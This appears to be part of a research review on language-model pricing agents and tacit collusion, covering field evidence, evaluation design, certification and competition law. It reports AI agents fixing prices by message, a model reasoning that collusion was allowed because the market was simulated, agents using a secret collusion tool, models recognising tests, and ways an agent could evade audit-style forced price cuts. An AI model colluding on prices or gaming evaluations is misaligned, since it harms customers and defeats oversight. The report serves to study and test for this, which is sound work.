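Delta and Virgin Atlantic, two of the adopters that Fish and colleagues name, buy their pricing software from Fetcherr, and that software is not a language model. Fetcherr's chief AI officer told Silk, in *Uri Yerushalmi of Fetcherr on how its AI tools suggest fares*, that the system uses the same techniques as ChatGPT but learns from airline and public data instead of text. It predicts demand for a particular departure at each possible price. Because it was not trained on text, it could not have learned to avoid price wars from court cases or business books, as a language model might.

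*Delta Uses AI to Set Personalised Prices for Some Flights* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Fetcherr priced 1 percent of Delta's inventory in November 2024 and about 3 percent of its domestic flights by July 2025, and that Delta was aiming for 20 percent by the end of that year. In August 2026, Xataka's *Las aerolíneas están a un paso de empezar a meter precios dinámicos* reported that Delta's chief executive wanted AI to take over more decisions, such as how many seats to release at each fare.

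For now, people make the final decision on prices. Delta (2025) told three US senators that its analysts "oversee and fine-tune" the recommendations, and Aviation Week's *Generative AI ‘Super Analyst’ May Change How Airlines Set Prices* quotes Fetcherr as saying analysts can always overrule the system. Delta was answering accusations about personalised fares, so it had a reason to stress the analysts' role.

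Xianyu, Alibaba's resale platform, does use a language model. Wang, You and colleagues (2025), in *LLP*, describe how it works. When someone lists a used phone, the system finds the 50 most similar products from the past 90 days. A model with seven billion parameters then reads all the descriptions, including details such as battery health, and suggests a price, which the seller can accept with one click or change. In the last stage of training, the model's reward was

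$$\text{reward} = \frac{1}{1+\alpha\left(\frac{\hat{p}-p}{p}\right)^2} \times r$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the suggested price, $p$ is the actual price, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily errors count. The factor $r$ is the share of the closest matches that the model used in its reasoning. The formula includes neither profit nor rivals' reactions. If other sellers raised their prices, the suggestions would rise too, so the system could spread a price rise. But it has no incentive to start one or to punish a seller who undercuts.

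The older system could price only 30 percent of products, and 40 percent of its suggestions were within 20 percent of the actual price. The new system withholds low-confidence prices, and when it covered the same share of products, 72 percent of its suggestions were that close. Wang and colleagues call this share an "adoption rate", but it measures accuracy, not how many sellers took the advice.

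Agents more like those in the experiments may soon appear in real markets. *How language model agents reshape price competition* mentions that AI vendors now offer designs for merchant agents that connect to a shop's inventory and pricing systems and prepare price changes for a person to approve.

The broadest measure of AI pricing comes from job advertisements. In *The rise of AI pricing*, Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026) searched US postings for pricing jobs that require AI skills. The share of pricing jobs requiring those skills rose from 0.12 percent in 2010 to a peak of 1.61 percent in 2021, and was 1.34 percent in early 2024. This growth is little evidence about the use of language models, because the list of skills consists mostly of older machine-learning methods and the data end around the time Fish and colleagues ran their first experiments. The method also misses firms that buy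 their software from a vendor, as Delta does. Conversely, Deloitte has the most AI pricing postings (Adams, Liu and Miller, 2026), and as a consultancy it may well be hiring people to set other firms' prices.

Firms that posted such jobs also increased their markups faster than others. This is a correlation, which Adams and colleagues explain with a model of a monopolist that uses AI to learn what its customers will pay. In the model, the markup rises even though the monopolist has no rivals to collude with.

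### Petrol stations and online sellers

Software that sets pump prices automatically became widely available in Germany in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how it affected stations' margins. They did not know which stations had adopted it or when, so they looked for abrupt, lasting changes in how each station set its prices. A 2020 version of the paper noted that most of these changes came at about the time the software became available. This timing suggests that the method detected adoption.

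A station's decision to adopt the software might depend on its margins, or a new manager might buy the software and also raise prices for other reasons. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt. A headquarters decides for many stations at once, so it is less likely to be reacting to conditions at any one of them.

In the 2020 working paper by Assad et al., adoption raised margins by 9 percent on average, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted, but rose by 28 percent when both did.

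If a station keeps 8 cents of a price of €1.40 per litre, a 28 percent higher margin adds only about 2 cents to the pump price. In the standard test market, where the competitive markup is a third of the price, the same percentage increase in margin would raise the price from 1.47 to about 1.61, which is a price index of 0.29. GPT-4 agents reached 0.49 with the prompt wording that led to lower prices. The two markets are too different for a close comparison, but the field result is at least no larger than the simulated one.

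The software had no effect at stations without competitors. If it raised margins only by predicting demand better, those stations should have gained too. The result therefore suggests that the increase depends on how competitors' prices interact, and tacit collusion is one possible explanation.

Another explanation is that competing stations bought the same software. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, raise the possibility in a separate article with the same title, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), that a shared supplier coordinates its customers' prices. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) offer a third explanation in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, arguing that a single firm with a superior algorithm can raise prices without any coordination. That fits the petrol stations less well, because margins did not change when only one of two stations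 adopted an algorithm.

Musolff, in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, found that online sellers, by contrast, at first cut their prices by 17 percent when they started using automatic repricing tools, and that market prices fell by 10 percent. The companies that make these tools then developed "resetting" strategies to stop the price wars. Suppose two sellers each have a cost of 10, and their tools undercut each other by a cent at a time until both prices are close to 10. One tool then raises its price to 15. The other, still set to stay a cent below, raises its price to 14.99, and the undercutting starts again. Musolff found that such resets get competitors to raise their prices.

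People wrote the resetting rule to raise prices, so it is not algorithmic collusion even in the broad sense, which excludes outcomes humans designed. Language models have produced something similar without such a rule. When Bichler and colleagues paired two differently connected agents, one set a high price and the other learned to stay just below it. The first sometimes cut its price briefly to win customers, or jumped back up to the maximum.

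Neither field study includes language models, so neither shows that these models collude. The studies do make one finding from the simulations more plausible, that sellers' software can raise prices through the way it reacts to other sellers' prices. They also show that the first effect of automation can be a price war.

### How people set prices

The experiments compare the prices set by language models with the Nash price. But a merchant who adopts a language model replaces a person or an older program, whose prices may not have been competitive either.

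The usual human benchmark is how collusion changes with the number of sellers. Huck, Normann and Oechssler had groups of two to five people choose how much to produce. Groups of two colluded to some extent, and groups of three produced roughly the Nash quantity. Groups of four or five never colluded, and some produced well above the Nash quantity. Keppo and colleagues' language-model agents did not follow this pattern, but they chose prices instead of quantities, so the results are not directly comparable.

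Larger groups of people don't fail because high prices stop being worth defending. In the standard pricing market, one can work out how patient sellers must be for the grim trigger to protect the monopoly price:

| Sellers | Profit each at the monopoly price | Profit from undercutting it | Nash profit | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.8 | 41.2 | 22.3 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 25.0 | 37.4 | 12.0 | 0.49 |
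| 4 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 8.1 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 16.9 | 34.3 | 6.2 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 31.4 | 2.8 | 0.75 |

Even ten sellers could hold the monopoly price if each had a discount factor of 0.95. The difficulty is that they must settle on that price without talking and trust that the others have done the same. Copies of one language model may find this easier than people do, because they tend to make the same choice in the same situation. The human results could therefore understate the risk of collusion between such copies in markets with four or five sellers.

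People also differ in how they set prices. Fish and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Han, Huffman and Liu in which managers with high cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high. Managers with lower cognitive skills preferred to undercut because they overestimated how profitable it would be. In practice, they also charged less, got into more price wars and earned less. A language model that avoids price wars would therefore raise prices more if it replaced a manager with lower cognitive skills than if it replaced one with high cognitive skills.

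Direct comparisons of people and language models are scarce. Struski and colleagues repeated Vernon Smith's auction with language models and compared the results with human results from 1962, but in that auction buyers as well as sellers name prices. An experiment that put human sellers and language models in the same pricing market, with the same instructions, would be more informative.

### What the test market leaves out

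Most of the simplifications in the standard simulated market make collusion easier than in a real one. The small number of sellers is the clearest example, as both the human experiments and the simulations with four or five agents indicate.

Agents in the standard market also see every rival's last price. This makes collusion easier because no agent can undercut the others in secret. Bichler and colleagues found that hiding rivals' prices was among the changes that lowered prices most. Visible prices are a realistic assumption in some industries. Delta says it files its fares publicly several times a day, and petrol stations display their prices on signs. The assumption is much less realistic where firms negotiate with each customer. Competitors would also find personalised prices harder to follow.

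Demand and costs hardly change in the test market, while real markets have seasons, sales and changing suppliers. These changes should make collusion harder, because sellers have to find a new high price after each one without talking. Changes that only one seller knows about are a bigger obstacle, since a rival can't tell whether a lower price is an attempt to undercut or the result of cheaper supplies. There is little evidence on this from language models, and the random variation in demand that Fish and colleagues added was too small to test it.

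No new seller can enter the simulated markets, which protects the high price. Suppose two sellers charge the monopoly price of 1.92 and a third enters with an equally good product at the same cost. The newcomer does best by charging about 1.59, which earns it 34.4 per period and cuts each rival's earnings from 33.75 to 14.2. If all three competed, it would earn only 12.0. A business with fixed costs of 15 per period would therefore stay out of a competitive market but has good reason to enter a collusive one. Random entry and exit weakened collusion between the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues, but no one has yet run a comparable test on language-model agents. Entry is also slow in some real markets, since a new petrol station needs a site and a new airline needs airport slots.

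Selling only one product could make collusion harder, because sellers with more products can divide them up, as Lin and colleagues' agents did when each took one of two products. It could also make collusion easier, because each seller has less to keep track of. Delta, by comparison, has tens of millions of fares.

Real sellers make other decisions besides price, and these can change the result altogether. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), learning programs choose advertising bids as well as prices. When customers find it hard to search for and compare products, the programs learn to keep their advertising bids low, and some of the saving reaches customers as lower prices. Data from Amazon fit this prediction, with algorithm use more strongly associated with lower prices where customers' search costs were higher. A simulation in which sellers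 set only prices could not show that this coordination benefits customers.

Finally, the agents in the experiments set prices themselves, whereas Delta's analysts and Xianyu's sellers can reject a suggestion. An analyst might refuse to match a competitor's price cut, which would weaken the punishment for undercutting, or might refuse to undercut competitors, which would help keep prices high. The effect probably depends on what kind of person reviews the suggestions.

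### A study that could connect them

To test the simulations, researchers need many similar local markets in which sellers adopt language-model pricing at different, recorded dates. They could then compare each market with those that had not yet adopted:

$$M_{kt} = \alpha_k + \gamma_t + \beta_1 A_{kt} + \beta_2 B_{kt} + \varepsilon_{kt}$$

$M_{kt}$ is the average margin in market $k$ in week $t$. The term $\alpha_k$ absorbs lasting differences between markets, $\gamma_t$ absorbs changes that affect all of them, such as a rise in wholesale costs, and $\varepsilon_{kt}$ is the error. $A_{kt}$ equals 1 when exactly one of two sellers uses a language model, and $B_{kt}$ equals 1 when both do. A separate comparison would cover markets with a single seller. Different explanations for higher margins predict different results:

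| Explanation | Single seller adopts | One of two adopts | Both adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model estimates demand better | Up | Up | Up |
| The model has an advantage over a rival's pricing method | No change | Up | Uncertain |
| Two models keep prices high by reacting to each other | No change | No change | Up |

The German petrol stations match the last row. The researchers could also test for punishment with a field version of the forced deviation test. One seller would cut its price for a day in randomly chosen markets, and the researchers would compare its rival's next prices with those in the remaining markets. They could give some pairs of sellers different models to see whether sharing a supplier matters. Before starting, they should simulate the same markets with the same models and publish the predicted prices, so that nobody could adjust the simulation to fit the results.

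Random assignment is possible in a live marketplace. *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a trial registered to run from December 2025 to May 2026, randomly assigns 2,000 contacts between buyers and sellers on Xianyu to four conditions to test whether generative AI helps buyers bargain. A study of collusion would be more expensive because it has to assign whole markets, and even a thousand sales in one town count as only one observation of how that town's sellers react to each other.

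A company that sells pricing software would be well placed to run such a study, because it knows when each customer started and could randomise the order in which customers start. Delta's gradual rollout already resembles part of this design. But Delta has described the routes in this rollout only as "test markets", and if it chose them because they were easy or profitable, later differences in fares could reflect that choice as much as the software.

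## What should a standard collusion evaluation contain, and who should run it?

A field study of language-model pricing can begin only after sellers have adopted the agents. A simulated evaluation can come first, but researchers have used such different instructions, markets and definitions of collusion that their results are hard to compare. Their experiments suggest eight parts for a standard test:

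| Part | What the tester does | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Stated claim | Says in advance whether the test measures capability or propensity | Taking obedience for a spontaneous tendency |
| Single-seller check | Gives the agent a market without rivals | Taking bad pricing for collusion or competition |
| Several markets | Has agents set prices, choose quantities and bid | Generalising from one kind of decision |
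| Varied text | Changes the wording, the currency and the numbers in the instructions | Taking a reaction to the text for a strategy |
| Varied rivals | Uses two to five sellers, including copies, other models and fixed programs | Clearing an agent that colludes only with certain rivals |
| Myopic comparison | Tells the same agent that only current profit counts | Taking ordinary price-following for punishment |
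| Forced deviations | Makes one agent change its price and records the rivals' replies | Taking a high price for a defended one |
| Verdict rule | Fixes the criteria before the first run | Choosing criteria that suit the result |

The audit by Tran and Yu comes closest to this list, but they tested GPT-5.2 with one wording, in one currency and only against itself.

### What the test claims, and about which agent

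A propensity test needs instructions that an ordinary merchant might write, but testers can easily write something more extreme. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Andon Labs ran its vending machine test on the model mainly to measure capabilities. The instructions told the model to "do what it takes to maximize profits" and informed it that only its final bank balance would count. Anthropic is not certain how much this wording contributed to the model's price-fixing in the test, but it advises developers to be more careful than with earlier models when they tell Opus 4.6 to maximise one narrow measure.

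An unofficial summary titled *Andon Labs* describes a version of the test for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which underperforming agents were threatened with shutdown. A cartel that forms under such a threat is weak evidence of how agents behave under ordinary instructions, so a report on agents' propensity to collude should include the full text the agents received.

The test should also cover the whole agent, including its memory and the program around the model. GPT-5.2 punished price cuts when it reasoned at high effort and kept notes between periods. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b did not punish them at the same effort, so effort alone does not explain the behaviour. But Tran and Yu could not separate the effect of the model from that of the notes, so GPT-5.2 might behave differently without notes.

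### Checking that the agent can price

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) presents litmus tests, which measure how a model chooses between conflicting aims. Each test produces three scores. The litmus score places the model between the two aims, for example between collusive and competitive pricing. The reliability score measures whether the model's choices are consistent enough for the litmus score to be meaningful. The competency score measures how well the model does in the same task, or a very similar one, when it has a single clear goal. Among models released between May 2024 and November 2025, newer ones generally had higher reliability and competency scores. The test for collusive pricing adapts the market in which GPT-4 agents had raised their prices.

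A competency test should base its pass mark on price as well as profit, because profit changes little near the most profitable price. With the standard cost and demand but only one seller, that price is 1.80, which earns 55.2 per period. Any price between about 1.66 and 1.94 earns at least 95 percent of that profit, so an agent could pass a 95 percent test with a price that is off by 14 cents, almost a third of the distance between the Nash and monopoly prices with two sellers. A 99 percent pass mark would still allow an error of about six cents.

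### Choosing the text and the rivals

How much an agent's behaviour changes with the wording of its instructions depends on the task. Fish, Shephard and colleagues tried 36 versions of their instructions in a test of patience and found little difference in the models' choices. But in the pricing market, two wordings of the same goal had led GPT-4 agents to clearly different prices. A tester therefore has to vary the wording in each market and can't rely on a stable result from another task.

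Numbers in the instructions need the same treatment. Tran and Yu added a line with a "reference price" to the instructions of 19 small models that they had trained to set prices. Twelve of the models adopted that price in place of the one they had learned. The standard instructions also contain such a number, the hint about the highest price any customer would pay. Even among trained pairs that had learned to sustain a high price, two of seven lost it when all money amounts were ten times as large.

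The benchmark should also depend on the rival. When the rival is a fixed program, testers should compare the agent with the best response to that program, not with the Nash outcome. For example, if the program always charges the monopoly price of 1.92, an agent maximizes its own profit by charging 1.66, which earns it 41.2. Its price index is then 0.41 and its profit index 1.65, so a tester who compared it with the Nash outcome would wrongly conclude that it was colluding.

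Forced price cuts should vary in size and length. In one of Tran and Yu's trained pairs, a cut of up to 5 percent was profitable even though the rival matched it, a 10 percent cut roughly broke even, and a 20 percent cut lost money. A tester could therefore change the verdict by choosing a different cut. Cuts lasting several periods would catch an agent that tolerates only brief ones. Some forced price rises would also help, since a seller that matches its rival's rises as well as its cuts may be following a simple rule.

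### A rule for the verdict

These measurements can lead to several verdicts besides "collusive" and "competitive":

| Prices and profits | Reply to a forced cut | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both above Nash | Stronger than a best response and than the myopic agent's reply, and the cut loses money | Tacit collusion |
| Both above Nash | No stronger than a best response | Algorithmic collusion in the broad sense, with no sign of punishment |
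| Prices above Nash, profits at or below it | Any | Overpricing by mistake |
| Both near Nash | Stronger than a best response when the tester starts the market at a high price | Competitive here, but able to defend a high price |
| Both near Nash | No stronger than a best response | No collusion found under the tested conditions |
| Agent fails the single-seller check | Any | No verdict on collusion |

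Customers are worse off in each of the first three cases, but the remedies differ.

Testers should set the rule for reaching a verdict before they see any results, because a large test is likely to produce false alarms. With 20 independent conditions, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. Testers should therefore rerun any condition that gives a surprising result before they reach a verdict.

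### How many runs are enough

GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. To find out what this implies about its usual behaviour, one can ask which true frequencies are compatible with $k$ cartel-like sessions out of $n$. The exact 95 percent interval runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, where

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025 \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025$$

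At the lower limit, $k$ or more cartel-like sessions would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. At the upper limit, $k$ or fewer would. The next table keeps the observed share at a quarter and adds the case in which no session is cartel-like:

| Runs | Cartel-like runs | 95% interval | Interval if none are cartel-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 3% to 65% | 0% to 37% |
| 20 | 5 | 9% to 49% | 0% to 17% |
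| 100 | 25 | 17% to 35% | 0% to 4% |

Eight sessions can show that an outcome is possible, but not whether it is rare or happens most of the time. Twenty runs, about the number in several of the larger experiments, still leave a wide range of possible collusion rates. A tester needs 72 runs without a single cartel-like outcome to bring the upper limit on that rate below 5 percent, and even 100 such runs are compatible with collusion in about one market out of 28.

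These numbers refer to separate runs. A run of 300 periods counts as one observation, not 300, because each price depends on the earlier ones. If the tester has trained the agent, each training run counts as one observation, because copies of one trained model will behave alike however often they play.

Comparing two models takes more runs than describing one. In internal simulations by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in four of 12. If the two models were equally prone to price-fixing, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in ten. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the cartel rate from 25 to 50 percent, a tester needs about 58 runs per model.

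Estimating an average can take fewer runs if the agents behave consistently from run to run. With 20 runs per instruction, Riemer and colleagues measured the average price of their DeepSeek agents to within seven cents under the basic instruction, but only to within 18 cents when they told the agents not to collude. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, measuring the average to within five cents would take about 40 runs under the basic instruction and 270 under the instruction not to collude.

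Testing every combination of three kinds of market, two wordings, two currencies and four groups of rivals would take 4,800 runs, with 100 for each of the 48 combinations. A tester can instead run each kind of market 100 times and spread the wordings, currencies and rivals evenly over those runs. This gives a good estimate of the overall frequency of collusion and of large differences between wordings, but not of the frequency in each combination.

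Even the smaller design, with 100 runs of two sellers over 300 periods, requires 60,000 decisions before any forced cuts are added. That is nearly 40 times as many as in the eight GPT-5.2 sessions. Tran and Yu spent about $245 on OpenAI's models, including those eight sessions, and ran the open models on their own server. Even if the eight sessions accounted for the whole sum, 100 runs at the same cost per decision would come to less than $10,000. That is not a serious obstacle for a developer or a public body, but cost could be one for a small merchant, or when the agents reason at length before setting each price.

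### What benchmarks, laboratories and institutes report

A benchmark can simulate a market in detail without testing for collusion. *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) puts 20 models into one supply chain. In each of six steps, the models bid for limited stock in first-price auctions, then set retail prices and write a short slogan. Simulated buyers have hidden tastes and are more likely to notice a seller whose slogan suits those tastes. Each buyer then chooses the cheapest seller it has noticed.

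Over ten runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned the most, with an average profit of 36,589 on starting funds of 22,500. Many others barely broke even, mostly because they failed to win stock. Qwen3 30B never produced a valid bid and so earned nothing.

Market-Bench measures profit, unsold demand, the stability of orders and how evenly sales divide among the sellers, but none of these is a measure of collusion. The benchmark has no Nash or monopoly outcome for comparison, and its six steps give sellers little time to learn how rivals react. Higher profit also counts as better performance, so successful collusion would improve a model's score. Zheng and colleagues warn that an agent can look stable simply because it hardly trades. Such inactivity could also be mistaken for restraint in bids or output.

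Laboratories and public institutes appear to have published little about tacit collusion. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 reports price collusion that was explicit rather than tacit. In one email, the model told a competitor that it and another seller were "aligning on $2.50 for standard items" and invited the competitor to price similarly. The card includes no frequency, competitive benchmark or test of what happened when a seller broke the agreement. Anthropic's later experiment with a public price board concerned tacit collusion but did not include price levels or forced price cuts.

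In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported "no new concerning alignment properties." Earlier Claude models had also joined price agreements, so price-fixing that carried over from them would not count as new.

Press reports are too inconsistent to replace a standard report. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) ranks Opus 5 first in the July vending round, with an average balance of $11,182, while TechRepublic had it slightly behind GPT-5.6 Sol, with about $7,000. The two articles may describe different versions of the test. A standard report would give the test version, the number of runs and the spread of results with each balance.

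The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has experience testing how models tend to behave. Over three working days, it examined an early version of Opus 4.6 for attempts to sabotage safety research, but did not test pricing. Its posts in spring 2026 cover cyber attacks, sabotage and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A pricing test would extend this work to a new kind of harm.

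### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently if it can tell that a market is simulated. UK AISI found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test in only 2.3 percent of interactions, compared with about 11 percent for two earlier Claude models. But when asked directly, it recognised a single interaction as a test 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 and 15 percent for the earlier models. So an agent's failure to mention a test is poor evidence that it believes the market is real. Apollo Research, another outside tester, saw Opus 4.6 mention being in a test so often that it decided not to give a formal assessment of the model.

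A model that recognizes a collusion test could collude either less or more than it would in deployment. Riemer and colleagues worry about an agent that competes during the test and colludes afterwards, and compare it to the Volkswagen cars that ran cleanly only under test conditions. Andon Labs published reasoning by Opus 4.8 that suggests a model might instead be less cautious in a test than with real customers. The model first considered whether anyone might report it for collusion, then concluded that "price coordination via messaging is allowed in this sim", and went ahead.

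Testers could estimate how the agents' belief about whether the market is real affects prices by telling them in half of the runs that it is a simulation. If prices differ between the halves, the belief matters. If they don't, the agents in the other half may have already guessed that the market was simulated, so the check cannot rule out an effect. Riemer and colleagues suggest a more direct method, in which the tester looks in the model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test and then suppresses those signs. Anthropic has used a related technique on Opus 4.6 in tests of deception and other misbehaviour. Such techniques require access to the model's internals, which outside testers usually lack.

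### Training to the test

Developers can also train a model until it passes a known test, perhaps unintentionally, since published tests end up in the text models learn from. Riemer and colleagues therefore want the test cases to stay off the public internet and to change often. Simulated markets make this fairly cheap because a program can generate any number of them. Fish, Shephard and colleagues contrast them with a well-known set of exam questions whose organisers spent $500,000 on rewards for contributors. A tester could draw new costs, product qualities and customer tastes for every run and still calculate the exact Nash and monopoly prices.

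A completely secret test would be hard for others to check. The tester could publish the method and the verdict rule but hold back the test markets in current use, then release them once they are retired.

Tran and Yu acknowledge that publishing their audit shows designers what an auditor would look for, but they judge that the benefit to regulators and developers outweighs this drawback. A designer who knew that auditors force price cuts for a single period could build an agent that ignores the first period of low prices and punishes the second. Auditors can reduce this risk by keeping the length, size and timing of the forced cuts secret.

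### Markets that cannot be cloned

An auditor cannot copy a real market, and the copy gives the forced deviation test much of its precision. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the rival's price due to chance, and $\rho$ the correlation between the chance movements in the two markets that the auditor compares. The variance of the difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(d) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

Two unrelated markets have $\rho = 0$. If two copies have $\rho = 0.9$, the variance is a tenth of that for unrelated markets, so an auditor without copies needs ten times as many forced cuts for the same accuracy. It makes sense to run the detailed tests before launch, in a replica with the seller's actual costs and instructions, and to use randomised price cuts or a regret audit afterwards as a coarser check.

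### Should agents need a certificate?

In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues go further and propose requiring agents to pass a test before they make decisions that affect markets. They set out principles for the test but leave the full design to others. The tester would judge prices and profits, not written reasoning, and would pair each agent with copies of itself and with programs known to collude or compete. To pass, the agent would have to price rationally and close to the Nash level. Low profit would not be enough, because an agent can also earn little by overcharging, as the DeepSeek agents did when told not to collude.

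The certificate would cover a fixed set of instructions. Further training, extra instructions or changes to the model's internals would void it, just as modifying a product can void its safety certificate.

They argue that collusion is hard to act against once an agent is deployed. The merchant's instructions and the agent's reasoning may both show no sign of collusion, leaving a later investigator with little evidence beyond high prices. Voluntary restraint is also unlikely to last, because a firm that avoids a profitable agent may fall behind one that uses it. Ghaemi's *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* also includes pre-deployment measures among the possible forms of regulation.

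Some objections to certification are practical. A narrow certificate covers one product, one set of instructions, one price scale and one region, so a large retailer might need thousands. A broad certificate covers many uses of a model but will miss some conditions in which the model colludes. Models also change quickly. Andon Labs published or contributed results on new Claude models in February, May, June and July 2026, and each model would have needed new tests. If a company lets software rewrite its agent's instructions every week, each rewrite would void the certificate.

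Riemer and colleagues' remedy shows how easily someone could undo a certified change. They made the DeepSeek model competitive by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal activity while it wrote. Adding the same list with every sign reversed produced a profit index of 0.78, the strongest collusion in any of their experiments. They conclude that a certified change must be hard to reverse, but they did not demonstrate a change that meets this requirement.

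The certifier might also mistake competent pricing for collusion. An agent can earn more than the Nash profit without colluding if its rival overcharges, although Riemer and colleagues write that sellers can do so only by colluding. Nobody knows the exact Nash price of a real product, either. Suppose two sellers have a true unit cost of 1.10, but the certifier believes it is 1.00. Competition would lead them to charge 1.56, but the certifier would expect 1.47 and judge their price to be a fifth of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

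Riemer and colleagues anticipate the objection that simulated markets are unrealistic. They argue that simple markets probably understate the danger, since real ones have stable competitors and predictable seasons that help sellers coordinate. But most simulations also leave out new competitors and hidden prices, which make coordination harder. They also argue that rejecting simulations would leave no way to analyse markets, which overlooks field studies such as the one on German petrol stations.

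Current evidence supports requiring collusion tests more strongly than it supports setting a pass mark. GPT-5.2 is the only commercial model with good evidence of punishment in pricing, and GPT-5.4 priced competitively in the standard market when Riemer and colleagues told it not to collude. This is too little evidence to justify their recommendation to presume that every reasoning agent will collude, but it is enough to justify asking developers and vendors for test results. Publishing those results could backfire, because a merchant might see a high profit index as a reason to use the model. Developers could avoid this by giving the detailed figures to a competition authority first.

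### Testing the group

An evaluation that certifies a single agent should also test it alongside other models, because market prices depend on all the agents in the market. In Jun Yeong Lee's experiment, DeepSeek sellers earned far more alongside Gemini sellers than among themselves, which a test using only DeepSeek sellers would have missed.

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in the Cooperative AI Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, treat collusion as one of three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to work together. In conflict, their goals differ and they fail to cooperate. In collusion, they do cooperate, but their cooperation is undesirable because it harms people outside the group. A benchmark that rewards cooperation in general would therefore give a price-fixing agent a good score. Fish, Shephard and colleagues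 note a related inconsistency in existing tests of models in games. Some tests reward cooperation and others reward rational play, although the two conflict in a prisoner's dilemma.

Some recent tests examine agents in groups. In *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in two games a secret tool for colluding. The agents used it when it gave them an advantage, even though it was described as unfair and harmful to others. The researchers could not have observed this choice by testing a single agent, because it would have had no one to collude with.

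*Colosseum* (2026) studies agents that are supposed to work as a team, for example to schedule meetings or run a hospital. It examines whether a model that reads the agents' messages can detect collusion well enough, or whether auditors also need measures based on the agents' actions. To make such measures possible, its tasks divide the team's total reward into a part for each agent. Pricing tests could similarly report each seller's profit and the customers' loss separately.

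Testers can't cover every combination of models. If sellers can use the same model, ten models can form 55 markets with two sellers and 715 with four, and running each four-seller market 100 times would take 71,500 runs. A workable compromise is a reference panel made up of a few widely used models, a seller that always plays its best response, one that punishes price cuts and one that holds a high price. Testers would test every new agent against the same panel and replace panel members as the market changed.

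Developers can test a model before release and examine its internals, but they don't know what instructions merchants will write, and they benefit from a good result. Vendors of pricing software know the instructions and can test the finished agent, but they have little reason to look for a fault that raises their customers' profits. Neither can easily test competitors' agents together in one market, since rival vendors won't want to show each other their software.

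An independent tester could run such mixed markets without revealing one vendor's agent to another. A public AI institute and a competition authority would be well suited to do this together, because the institute has experience with models that recognise when they are being tested and the authority knows how markets behave. After launch, an online marketplace is best placed to monitor the agents as a group, since it sees every seller's prices and sales. But a marketplace that charges a percentage of each sale may earn more when prices are high, so the independent tester should have access to the same records.

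## Does competition law reach prices that no one agreed on?

Suppose a tester finds that two shops' agents keep prices high by responding to each other's price cuts. Customers are paying too much, but the shops have probably not broken US or EU competition law, which generally requires some form of agreement or contact between competitors. Most recent cases and new statutes on pricing software concern competitors who share a supplier or confidential data, and these two shops share neither.

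### Two shops without an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits every "contract, combination . . ., or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. All three require at least two parties. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, restated that competitors may therefore adopt the same policy, even if they do so because they have watched each other, as long as each decides for itself. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism.

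The two shops fit that description. Each owner told a language model to maximise long-run profit, the models saw each other's posted prices, and both ended up at 1.92, the monopoly price of the standard test market. The owners never spoke, and the agents could not exchange messages. A customer who sued under section 1 would have to identify an agreement that restrains competition. The only contracts are between each shop and its AI supplier, and they leave each shop free to set its own prices.

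The word "tacit" can be confusing because US courts and economists use it differently. US courts accept that an agreement can be tacit, meaning that people reached a common understanding without stating it. Tacit collusion in the economic sense requires no such understanding. Plaintiffs can prove an agreement indirectly by showing parallel prices plus other facts that are hard to explain unless the sellers had agreed. But a seller who expects to earn more by matching price cuts has a reason to match them without any agreement, so even clear evidence that two agents punish each other's cuts would add little to such a case. Sethi disputes the claim that algorithmic pricing involves no agreement, and would presumably give this evidence more weight.

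EU law is somewhat broader. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty covers both agreements and "concerted practices", in which competitors knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice applied this to Lithuanian travel agencies that sold through a shared booking platform, Eturas, which had capped customers' discounts at 3 percent. According to Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' briefings, the court held that agencies could be liable if they knew about the cap, even without an explicit agreement. The two shops received no such common message. In a 1993 case about wood pulp, the same court ruled that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them. Each agent learning from posted prices would plausibly explain the shops' prices, so Article 101 probably does not cover the shops either.

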